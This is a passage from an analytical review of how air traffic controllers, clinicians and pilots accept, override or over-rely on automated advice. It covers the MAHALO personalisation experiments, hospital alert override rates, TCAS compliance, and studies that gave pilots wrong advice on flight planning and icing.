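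Six solutions are too few to identify an inconsistent controller's preference reliably. If she turns aircraft A in 60 percent of cases and B in 40 percent, with no pattern to her choices, A will be her more frequent choice in six attempts only 54 percent of the time. The two will tie 28 percent of the time, and B will be ahead the remaining 18 percent. More data would identify her preference correctly, but an aid that always proposed turning A would still match her in only 60 percent of cases. To do better, it would need information about what makes her choose one or the other.

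In earlier work summarised in the MAHALO paper, van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 12 novices' solutions. The networks predicted choices better for more consistent novices. They also outperformed networks trained on everyone's solutions, so the novices had individual habits that the networks could learn.

CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Union's summary of the project, notes that the advice always moved only one aircraft. This further limited the personal models, because a controller who preferred to turn both aircraft slightly could not receive matching advice, even if the researchers had identified her preference correctly.

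Controllers could accept a proposal unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, reverse the turn, or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Only the Swedish simulator also let them reject the proposal and work with the other aircraft. In Italy, "acceptance" therefore measured how much controllers altered the advice.

The simulator then paused, and controllers rated their agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. They also rated, on a six-point scale, how closely the system's solution to the conflict matched the one they would have chosen. The table shows which advice scored highest on these two ratings and which advice controllers changed least, measured by the distance at which the two aircraft passed.

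| Site and scenario | Most similar to own solution | Highest agreement | Smallest change to the passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | optimised | optimised | optimised |
| Italy, B | no significant difference | depended on transparency | no significant difference |
| Sweden, A | personal and optimised | personal and optimised | personal, but no pairwise difference was significant |
| Sweden, B | personal and group | personal and group | personal and group |

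In the Italian scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice, which was built from those solutions. They also agreed with the optimised advice more and mostly accepted it unchanged. On average, they altered its passing distance by 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In the Swedish scenario B, controllers rated the optimised advice lowest for both similarity and agreement, and often changed it.

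Agreement therefore followed perceived similarity more closely than the labels "personal", "group" and "optimised". The MAHALO paper nonetheless concludes that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable. CORDIS reports more cautiously that personalisation had an effect but that its direction varied, which fits the results better.

### What perceived similarity measures

The link between agreement and similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because each controller rated both in the same pause, just after deciding what to do with the advice. A controller who liked the advice may have felt that she would have come up with it herself, which could produce the link even if the advice bore little resemblance to how she usually solved the conflict.

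The Italian result has other possible explanations. The hand-built models may have represented the controllers poorly. Westin and colleagues consider the personal models the least stable of the three kinds, and for some controllers the personal and optimised advice was very similar.

Timing may also have contributed. In Italy, the optimised advice arrived 20 seconds into the scenario, earlier than most of the personal advice. A controller who receives a sensible proposal before she has formed a plan can adopt it as her own, and may then sincerely report that she would have done the same. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because optimised advice had no such advantage in the Italian scenario B.

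If early advice does shape what controllers later call their own solution, it also affects how they check that advice. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw design guidelines from MAHALO and recommend presenting advice before operators have decided how to act. This may reduce friction, but it also leaves operators without an answer of their own to compare with the machine's.

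The ratings did not always match behaviour either. In the Swedish scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as similar to their own approach and agreed with it more than with the group advice. Yet they changed its passing distance by an average of 2.02 nautical miles, against 1.45 for the group advice and 0.70 for the personal advice. The pairwise differences between the types of advice were not significant. Still, a controller can see a manoeuvre as similar to her own and disagree about how much space it should leave.

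### Showing the intended separation

MAHALO's lowest level of transparency showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added the Solution Space Diagram, and the highest also added a text explanation that included the intended separation between the aircraft.

The researchers expected more favourable responses with more transparency, but they found no significant main effect, and the data leaned in the opposite direction. They suggest that a controller who sees the intended distance can compare it with the distance she prefers. If the two are close, the explanation gives her no reason to object, but if they are far apart, it shows her a disagreement that a heading line alone might have hidden.

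To examine this, they used the distances each controller had left in the manual session weeks earlier. They grouped controllers by whether their average was closer to or farther from the distance the optimised advice aimed for. Unlike the similarity ratings, this measure of fit did not depend on how controllers felt about the advice.

With greater transparency, the closer group's responses generally stayed the same or became more favourable, while the farther group tended to respond less favourably and make larger changes. In the Italian scenario A, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the closer group did when they saw only the heading line. With the text explanation, the closer group agreed more, though this second difference was not significant. In scenario B with the text explanation, the median controller in the closer group left the distance unchanged, while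 the median controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

These findings came from exploratory comparisons between small groups, nine against nine in Italy and seven against seven in Sweden. The dividing line between groups was somewhat arbitrary. In the Italian scenario B, the closer group was less than 1.0 nautical mile from the optimised distance and the farther group more than 1.1. If the researchers tested all seven measures at every level of transparency in all four combinations of site and scenario, they made 84 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four significant results. They report 11, and all but one went in the expected direction. Because the measures overlap, this excess is only suggestive.

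The comparison is also the closest these experiments came to testing reason match. The text explanation stated a goal behind the manoeuvre, which let controllers see whether they shared it. Transparency may have had no overall effect on acceptance because it made some controllers more likely to accept the advice and others less likely. Westin and colleagues accordingly argue that transparency should aim to help users make an informed decision about whether the advice suits the situation, rather than to raise acceptance as such.

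They suggest letting controllers adjust some settings, above all the separation margin, while the software optimises the rest. The software would then not need to infer a person's whole style from a few solutions. It could also stay partly independent of the controller by aiming for the distance she asks for but calculating the turn itself. That way it need not repeat her misjudgements of how aircraft turn, as a system trained to imitate her headings might. MAHALO did not test adjustable margins, though, and an unwise margin would still lead to bad advice.

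Cocchioni and colleagues take a similar position. They consider separation distance a suitable preference to personalise, but warn that imitating each controller could make the overall system less efficient. They recommend that the software look for good solutions, adapt them to the user's preferences where appropriate, and, when a solution goes against those preferences, explain why it is better.

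### The missing errors

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) presented the Shannon results in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*. They said they studied acceptance because controllers might leave useful automation unused. Safe advice was enough for that purpose, but it gave controllers no errors to detect.

MAHALO did not fill the gap. The results paper mentions no deliberately unsafe advice, though it does not state that every proposal was safe. The optimised advice was meant to keep aircraft at least 6.6 nautical miles apart, above the required five. CORDIS discusses poorly functioning automation only hypothetically, suggesting that greater transparency ought to lower acceptance of bad advice. This is plausible, because controllers in the farther group did use the information to question advice. However, they were questioning a margin they disliked, and they might not have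 noticed a dangerous one that was close to their own preference.

When an experiment includes no wrong advice, it is easy to assume that advice matching the controller's own solution is correct. Cocchioni and colleagues illustrate the difference between strategic conformance and transparency with a chart of four imaginary AI systems. In the chart, a system that matches the controller is "doing the right thing", and one that does not is doing "a strange thing". They conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. This causes no trouble in an experiment with only safe advice. In operation, however, a controller has to find out whether a proposal is right, and its resemblance to her own solution does not show that it is.

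In 2015, Westin and colleagues had already warned that well-designed explanations can foster acceptance and trust but can also conceal automation errors. They cited a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which the MAHALO paper also cites as an example of telling users why a decision aid might err. The 2015 experiment did not test this warning. Westin and colleagues also acknowledged that strategic conformance does not indicate how good a decision is and will sometimes reproduce human errors.

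It also proposes introducing new automation with software that closely matches each controller's solutions at first, then gradually moves towards better ones as trust develops, until it acts as a kind of trainer. This might overcome early resistance, but none of the three projects followed controllers for long enough to find out. Controllers who are used to accepting familiar proposals may also keep accepting the software's advice after it starts to depart from their methods, even when it does so by mistake.

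The replay method could have tested some of this. If a controller had let two aircraft come too close in the manual session, the researchers could later have shown her that failed solution in disguise, mixed in with safe ones and with a colleague's failures. If she rejected wrong advice at the rates observed in MUFASA, she would catch 43 percent of her colleague's errors but only 25 percent of her own. She might catch most of both, since she can see a loss of separation on the radar picture. Or she might catch more of her own errors than her colleague's, having learned from them since.

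## Why clinicians and pilots override alerts in practice

Unlike the controllers in these simulators, doctors receive a lot of automated advice that is wrong or irrelevant. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may warn her that the patient is allergic to the drug, that it interacts with another medicine or that the dose is too high. Other alerts remind her to offer a vaccine or suggest that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She can act on an alert or *override* it, which means dismissing it and proceeding as planned. The software logs her response, so researchers can study how clinicians react to hundreds of thousands of alerts in real work.

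### How often clinicians override alerts

Published override rates have been high for two decades. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) cited studies in which clinicians overrode or ignored 54 to 91 percent of suggestions from decision support software. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cited a range of 49 to 96 percent from an older systematic review. The 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found rates of 46.2 to 96.2 percent in 23 studies. According to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, also from 2020, rates were as high as they had been more than a decade earlier, despite international efforts to improve the alerts.

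Override rates in newer studies are no lower. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians do not accept about 90 percent of alerts. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023 and 2024. One information systems specialist there considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20 percent of the time.

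Override rates vary with the kind of alert and how easy it is to dismiss. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, the median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of reminders about recommended care, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40 percent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. These practices had screened out many of the less important warnings. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to get a new password from a pharmacist before prescribing a contraindicated pair of drugs. They still overrode 65.3 percent of the warnings, so discussing the risk with a pharmacist often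 did not change their decision.

### What an override can mean

A doctor may override an alert because it is a false alarm, she knows of an exception, she is too busy to read it, or she disagrees with it, and the log looks the same in each case.

Suppose 2 percent of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and an alert fires for 80 percent of them and for 10 percent of everyone else. Only 14 percent of its warnings are correct, and a doctor who made no mistakes would override the other 86 percent. A doctor who dismissed 86 percent of the warnings at random would have the same override rate, but would dismiss 86 percent of the warnings about patients who did have sepsis.

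Hospitals often choose to accept many false alarms. Staff who oversee alerts at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that safety leaders worry more about a missed warning than about an unnecessary one. The information systems team meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1 percent of the time or less. But the committees that requested these alerts are reluctant to give them up, and the hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts each month.

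To find out how many overrides are justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review them against guidelines and patient records. The 2020 review gives these ranges for five types of alert:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
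| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. Most overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate in every study. For kidney function warnings, the share was as low as 27 percent, so doctors had dismissed many warnings they should have followed. Sittig and colleagues listed good reasons for an override, such as a patient who already tolerates the drug, but noted that nearly all the alerts in the older studies behind their range were correct.

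Doctors also follow part of an alert's advice in some overrides. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding an interaction alert was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1 percent). If they did what they said, they followed part of the advice in about 60 percent of the recorded overrides.

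Another study, cited in the paper on password overrides, recorded an override rate of 91.5 percent. The doctors in that study already knew about 82 percent of the interactions, so the warnings gave them little new information, and overriding one did not necessarily mean they thought it was wrong.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override many of them. At Kaiser Permanente Northwest, the health plan where Sittig and colleagues work, earlier evaluations had found that alerts reduced the prescribing of contraindicated drugs by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Doctors there ignored many of the alerts but still rated them as worth the time.

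### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Hospitals commonly blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*, a term that covers two different processes. In *cognitive overload*, clinicians get more information than they have time to sort, so they miss important warnings among the unimportant ones. In *desensitisation*, they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Hospitals can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by changing an alert's appearance or withdrawing it after a time.

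Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013, which included nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. At the latter rate, a clinician at the upper quartile for repeats (35.1 percent) would accept reminders about a third less often than one at the lower quartile (16.5 percent). Acceptance did not depend on how many patients a clinician saw or how many visits she handled in a year.

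The researchers also followed six new reminders and found no decline in clinicians' interest over time, though interest may decline with other alerts. In a study they cite, doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

These results support overload more than desensitisation, but cause and effect may also run the other way. If a clinician dismisses a reminder and the patient still lacks the vaccine, the software may repeat the reminder at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more of them, and more repeats, whatever their reasons for dismissing the first ones. Ancker and colleagues also could not read more than a million alerts to judge which were informative, so they used repetition as a proxy. For drug alerts, the associations were similar in size but mostly not statistically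 significant, and acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

The lack of a workload effect seems to conflict with what doctors report. In the Kaiser Permanente survey, which 110 of 225 primary care doctors returned, 80 percent said they were less likely to accept alerts when they were behind schedule. But a yearly count of visits is a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is on a particular afternoon, so both findings could be true. The survey evidence is also unclear, because Sittig and colleagues report in one place that doctors who were often late accepted alerts about as readily as others, and in another that they accepted safety alerts less.

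Air traffic controllers at Shannon reacted to pressure in the opposite way, accepting more of the software's proposals in busy traffic. One explanation for both reactions is that people under pressure choose whatever lets them get on with their work. A controller who accepts a proposal has solved the conflict, but a doctor who accepts a warning may have to cancel the prescription and find another drug, so overriding it is quicker. If so, time pressure makes both groups check less, which leads controllers to over-rely on the software and doctors to under-rely on it.

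### Alerts that ignore what the clinician knows

Clinicians might not read an alert because they are overloaded. Interviews and written comments also describe alerts that clinicians read but rejected because they knew something the software had not accounted for.

Of the 22 people Khan and Schnipper interviewed, 15 were clinicians who received the alerts. These clinicians rarely found the sepsis alerts accurate or informative. A doctor who has ordered blood cultures evidently suspects an infection already, but the alert may still prompt her to consider one. Others complained of allergy warnings for drugs the patient had taken six times during the latest hospital stay. One said that staff had long ago recorded itching, a possible side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so every new opioid order triggered a warning. The sample was small and probably not typical, since only four of the roughly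 444 clinicians first invited accepted. The researchers recruited the other 11 individually, after colleagues suggested them.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave similar reasons in the comments they typed when overriding alerts. They left 85,886 comments in a year. Liu and colleagues selected eight alerts with many comments or overrides, and had two physicians and the language model GPT-4 separately summarise 3,919 of these comments. Clinicians dismissed an alert about a child's worsening vital signs because the child was at baseline or the medical team was already at the bedside. They dismissed a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, because the patient already had it. Some who were reminded about flu vaccination left the vaccination to the patient's main team. The summaries do not include how often clinicians gave each reason.

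Some of these comments exposed faults in the software. Liu and colleagues describe an alert that advised emergency doctors to give insulin. Doctors often commented that the patient was already on it, and an investigation found that the alert's logic missed certain earlier doses. Another group used override comments to identify malfunctions in 26 percent of alert rules. In such cases, clinicians had noticed errors in the assistant, but the log recorded only that they had rejected its advice.

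These complaints are mainly about missing information and only partly about a different way of reasoning. A doctor might agree that low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis, but know that this patient's pressure is always low. If the software had that fact, its advice would be more accurate and closer to her own view. This differs from tuning an assistant to agree with its user without making it more accurate.

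Even so, some of the proposed fixes could reproduce a clinician's mistakes. Khan and Schnipper suggest that a clinician could permanently change the sepsis threshold for a patient with severe heart failure whose blood pressure is always around 90/50. This would prevent many false alarms. But if the patient later developed sepsis and the clinician attributed his low pressure to his heart, the alert would not fire, because its new threshold is based on the same assumption. Suppressing the alert after she orders blood cultures carries less of this risk, because she is already investigating an infection.

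### Alerts that come too late or give no reasons

For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues interviewed six nurses and nine clinicians who prescribe antibiotics at the University of Pennsylvania Health System. One prescriber said that if she had followed a patient for a few days and was confident in her treatment plan, she would dismiss a sepsis alert just to get it off the screen.

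When an alert arrives after the decision, the clinician already has her own answer to compare with the software's. Critiquing systems, discussed later, try to use this advantage. But a confident clinician in the middle of another task may not make the comparison. Earlier alerts have their own problems. A clinical lead at Brigham and Women's described a warning about a critical test result that appears five days later, just as the doctor is about to discharge the patient. The lead thought this was the wrong moment, but said the better, earlier moments were already crowded.

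The Penn clinicians also disliked alerts that gave no clear explanation. Some preferred to trust their overall impression of the patient. They wanted to see how the vital signs and laboratory results had changed, which variables had produced the warning, and how the developers had tested the model. A nurse pointed out that a patient's heart rate may rise simply because he is walking with a physiotherapist. Seeing the trend would let her recognise this at once.

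Some of the other things they wanted would do less to help them check the advice. Many wanted a plain statement, such as an 80 percent chance of septic shock within 24 hours. One doctor said they would be readier to start antibiotics if told that a patient had a greater than 30 percent chance of dying in hospital. Such a number could prompt useful treatment, but the doctor cannot verify it at the bedside, and a wrong number might be just as persuasive. Silvestri and colleagues asked about a hypothetical system and did not test anyone's response to its errors, so the interviews don't show whether wrong numbers would persuade doctors. All the participants also had less than ten years of hospital experience.

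A survey of Dutch general practitioners shows that doctors may decline software even when they agree with its advice. In 2011, Medlock, Eslami and colleagues asked them about 20 rules for prescribing to older patients (*For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, 2017). One rule was to check potassium and kidney function within two weeks after a patient starts an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug. Of the 43 doctors invited, 28 answered for at least one rule and 20 for all of them.

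For 17 of the 20 rules, most of the doctors surveyed wanted the software's support. Their most common reason for declining it, given in about 60 percent of refusals, was that they could easily recognise when a patient needed the treatment. They cited frequent software errors in only 7 percent of refusals. Doctors were more likely to want support for rules they considered part of minimal care, but less likely to want it for rules they expected to follow anyway.

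People don't always welcome advice that resembles their own judgment. An air traffic controller has to resolve every conflict, so a proposal that matches her plan saves her work, whereas a reminder to do what a doctor was about to do only interrupts her. But the doctor may overestimate how reliably she would have done it, since she doesn't notice the patients she overlooks. The Dutch doctors themselves typically estimated that they followed the rules in only 70 percent of the cases where the rules applied.

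### Redesigned alerts and prescribing errors

Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014), in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, tested whether a better display would reduce errors rather than just raise acceptance. Twenty prescribers from a Veterans Affairs medical center worked through three fictional patient cases twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the hospital's existing alerts and once with a redesigned version. Half started with the existing alerts. The cases could trigger up to 19 alerts about allergies, drug interactions and kidney function.

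The new design put all the alerts for an order in one table, which appeared as soon as the prescriber entered the prescription. It showed similar information in the same column, put the patient's clinical data closer to the decision, and expanded the window so that every warning was visible without scrolling. It replaced general words like "danger" with headings such as "adverse reaction" and "low creatinine clearance", which the designers thought were closer to prescribers' own terms. The redesign was partly a presentation match, but it also included changes that would help any reader.

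Some alerts in the cases were inappropriate. Before the experiment, a pharmacist and a physician had listed the correct and incorrect responses to each task. Prescribers made an error if they failed to act on a valid alert or acted on an inappropriate one. The median number of errors fell from four to two per session, out of a possible 11, and the median time spent resolving alerts in the final case fell from 85 to 56 seconds.

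This is stronger evidence than a higher acceptance rate, because prescribers could not do well by following every alert. But the total combines the two kinds of error, so the improvement might come mostly from prescribers heeding more valid alerts. The prescribers also knew they were comparing two designs, so they may have been more attentive than they would be in a clinic. Indiana University School of Medicine (2014) quotes Russ as saying that errors were still too frequent after the redesign, and reports that repeating alerts within the same ordering session did little to reduce errors.

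Familiarity cannot explain the result, because the prescribers did better with the less familiar display. All of them had used the hospital's ordering software, which the old design was modelled on, for at least a year, and they received no training on the new design. A display can therefore suit the way people think about a decision without resembling the one they are used to.

Other design changes have affected how doctors handle alerts more than what they prescribe. In a randomised crossover trial, *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription*, participants opened an average of 7.1 alerts with one layout and 4.4 with the other, and they rejected fewer with the first. The first layout looked clearly better on these two measures, but the number of prescriptions participants corrected did not differ significantly (2.9 with the first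 and 2.3 with the second).

Clinicians' preferences can also be a poor guide to which alerts prevent errors. The Penn clinicians preferred alerts they could read when convenient, without having to respond. But Russ and colleagues cite a simulation in which the error rate was 3.6 times higher with such alerts than with alerts that blocked the screen until the prescriber responded. Both kinds led to fewer errors than no alert.

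### Collision alerts in the cockpit

Pilots also disregard alerts, although they receive far fewer than clinicians do. Airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". American pilots should follow it unless they believe doing so would endanger the flight, or they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it.

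*What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, summarises a study of European radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 percent of resolution advisories. In 58 percent of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers about the same study, reports that 34 percent flew in the opposite direction.

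These figures partly reflect how the researchers defined compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) assesses responses at 8 and 12 seconds. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, which suggests that some pilots were slow rather than unwilling, though pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30 percent, however long the advisory lasted. About half the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough. Some may have accepted the advice but carried it out too gently.

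EUROCONTROL's earlier *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) gave a very different estimate of the share of advisories not followed, around 11 percent. The study included a survey of pilots, who may not report every failure or may not realise that they responded too late or too gently. Field estimates of under-reliance can therefore differ severalfold depending on whether researchers ask people or measure what they do.

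The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, according to its summary page, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. Lack of practice may be one reason. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers advisories to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 percent of the time. About 5 percent of pilots whose crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

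Pilots may also override an advisory because they compare it with what they see and reach a different conclusion. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, studied simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways and found that pilots sometimes disregarded an alert because they reached a different judgement from their own traffic display. For example, if the display shows where the other aircraft is but the alert responds to how quickly it is turning, a pilot who sees a comfortable gap might reject a correct warning. Designers could make the two agree by also displaying the turn, so that the pilot could check the alert.

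Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested several ways to improve compliance with TCAS. Airline pilots flew a simulator through busy traffic into Dallas–Fort Worth, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. These results give some support to the view that pilots need practice more than a better picture of the traffic, though other changes to the display might have worked.

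In another test, automating the response to advisories led to full compliance more often, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This manoeuvre may look wrong to pilots because it first takes them towards the altitude they are trying to avoid. If that is why compliance fell, automating the response did not remove pilots' disagreement with the instruction.

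Airbus takes a similar approach by letting the autopilot help fly the advisory. A separate function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, much as hospitals try to remove unnecessary alerts.

The two settings differ in who is likely to be right when person and machine disagree. A doctor often has information about the patient that the software lacks. A pilot may also have information that TCAS lacks, for instance that the other crew is about to level off. But when both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who moves the opposite way on her own judgement may fly towards the other aircraft as it follows its own instruction. It is therefore harder for a pilot than for a doctor to justify an override by what she can see.

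### Wrong alerts that people follow

Field data show large-scale under-reliance but reveal much less about over-reliance, because researchers usually review only the alerts that people rejected. In the Harvard-affiliated practices, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The reviewers did not examine the alerts that clinicians accepted.

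Suppose the same share of all overrides in these practices was appropriate. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians would have accepted 40, rightly overridden 41 and wrongly overridden 19. If all 40 accepted alerts were correct, clinicians followed 68 percent of the correct alerts and none of the incorrect ones. If only 20 were correct, they followed 51 percent of the correct alerts and 33 percent of the incorrect ones. The override rate and the reviewers' verdicts would be the same in both cases.

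Suppose the hospital redesigns the alerts to fit clinicians' reasoning better, and acceptance rises from 40 to 55 percent. The 15 additional acceptances might all come from the 19 alerts that clinicians had wrongly dismissed, which would be a great improvement, or they might come from the 41 that clinicians had rightly dismissed. The hospital couldn't tell which had happened from the log or from clinicians' satisfaction with the new alerts.

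Studies of patient outcomes occasionally reveal harm from alerts. A 2025 systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that alerts improved prescribing in almost all the studies it covered. But it also describes an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, and four patients who needed treatment immediately got it late. At another hospital, surgical infections increased after staff began receiving an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses for heart operations. Both alerts were reasonable for most patients but may have been wrong for some, who might have benefited from more overrides.

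A hospital could look for such cases by having experts review a random sample of accepted alerts along with the overrides, before and after a redesign. The reviewers would have to judge each case without knowing what the clinician did, because a prescription can look correct just because it follows an alert. Experiments that plant wrong AI output avoid much of this work, since the researchers know in advance which advice clinicians should reject.

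## Experiments in which pilots and clinicians received wrong advice

An early experiment, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), gave 30 professional pilots four cases of bad weather and a program that helps airline crews change their route in mid-flight. The program looked for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain, but it treated the weather forecast as certain. In one case this flaw led the program to recommend a poor route, and the researchers chose that case to see whether pilots would reject the recommendation.

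### A route between two thunderstorms

Ten pilots used each of three versions of the program. With the simplest, they sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, flying time and best altitudes. With another, they could also ask the computer for a route. The most active version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, on the assumption that the pilot wanted to avoid all turbulence and rain.

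In the critical case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio ran into scattered thunderstorms. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. With its strictest limits on turbulence and rain, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge, although passing to the west was a better choice.

| | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
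|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out routes both east and west | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

More pilots chose the poor route when the computer proposed it, as the researchers had predicted. But the groups were so small that a difference of one pilot versus four would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time even if the proposal had no effect.

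Nearly all the pilots who accepted the automatic route also worked out a western route. Several then noticed moderate turbulence along the last third of the western route, rejected it for that reason, and accepted the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might move. They had examined the western route more critically than the computer's. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

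Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation and trace pilots' choices to what each version of the program led them to look at. The program also improved some decisions. In another case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel than going north. Three pilots in this group had not checked the wind. All ten pilots with the automatic route went north.

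The experiment neither varied nor measured fit, but the opening case suggests how a match might discourage checking. All 30 pilots flew north of a line of thunderstorms, which the computer also recommended. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 took its northern route, typically after looking at it on the national map and deciding it was fine. One of them had already decided to go north when he asked for a route, and he remarked that the result looked like what he had in mind. The other ten pilots had to sketch each leg, so they saw how close such a route came to the storm, and six of them stayed farther away from it.

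The computer's route was reasonable, so nobody missed an error. Agreement about the general direction may have made the details seem settled, but the sketching is an equally good explanation, since it forced pilots to zoom in. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know which way each pilot wanted to go before the computer proposed a route.

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, by the same researchers (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual safeguard against software that fails in situations its designers did not anticipate. The results for pilots suggest that this safeguard depends on when the person gets involved. Given the same weather data, a pilot who starts from the computer's plan may look at different parts of it than one who starts from a blank map. The researchers also ran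 the flight-planning experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and describe it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Wrong advice was far more harmful in an experiment on aircraft icing, where pilots had little time to compare alternatives. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. The pilot should lower the nose for a wing stall but raise it for a tailplane stall, so misidentifying the problem can make it worse.

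*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) summarises an experiment that Sarter and Schroeder ran with 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that showed what to do. The displays were correct 70 percent of the time.

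Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 percent of cases. With an aid, they stalled in 18 percent of cases when its information was accurate and in 89 percent when it was inaccurate. These figures combine the two displays. If they apply to all the approaches, pilots with an aid that is right 70 percent of the time would stall in about 39 percent of cases, more often than without one. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time for pilots to stall no more often than without it. The 83 percent figure is a rough estimate, because pilots might respond differently to a more reliable aid.

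*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder's own report, adds that wrong information was especially harmful with command displays. This is probably because a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the shaking she feels suggests a wing stall. If the display tells her to raise the nose, she doesn't have to choose, so she may miss this sign. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for command displays when a pilot has to act immediately and a wrong action would not be too dangerous.

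Wrong advice also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The same research programme had surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, and 93 percent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, so this check would not expose wrong advice about ice there. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in pilots' knowledge of icing.

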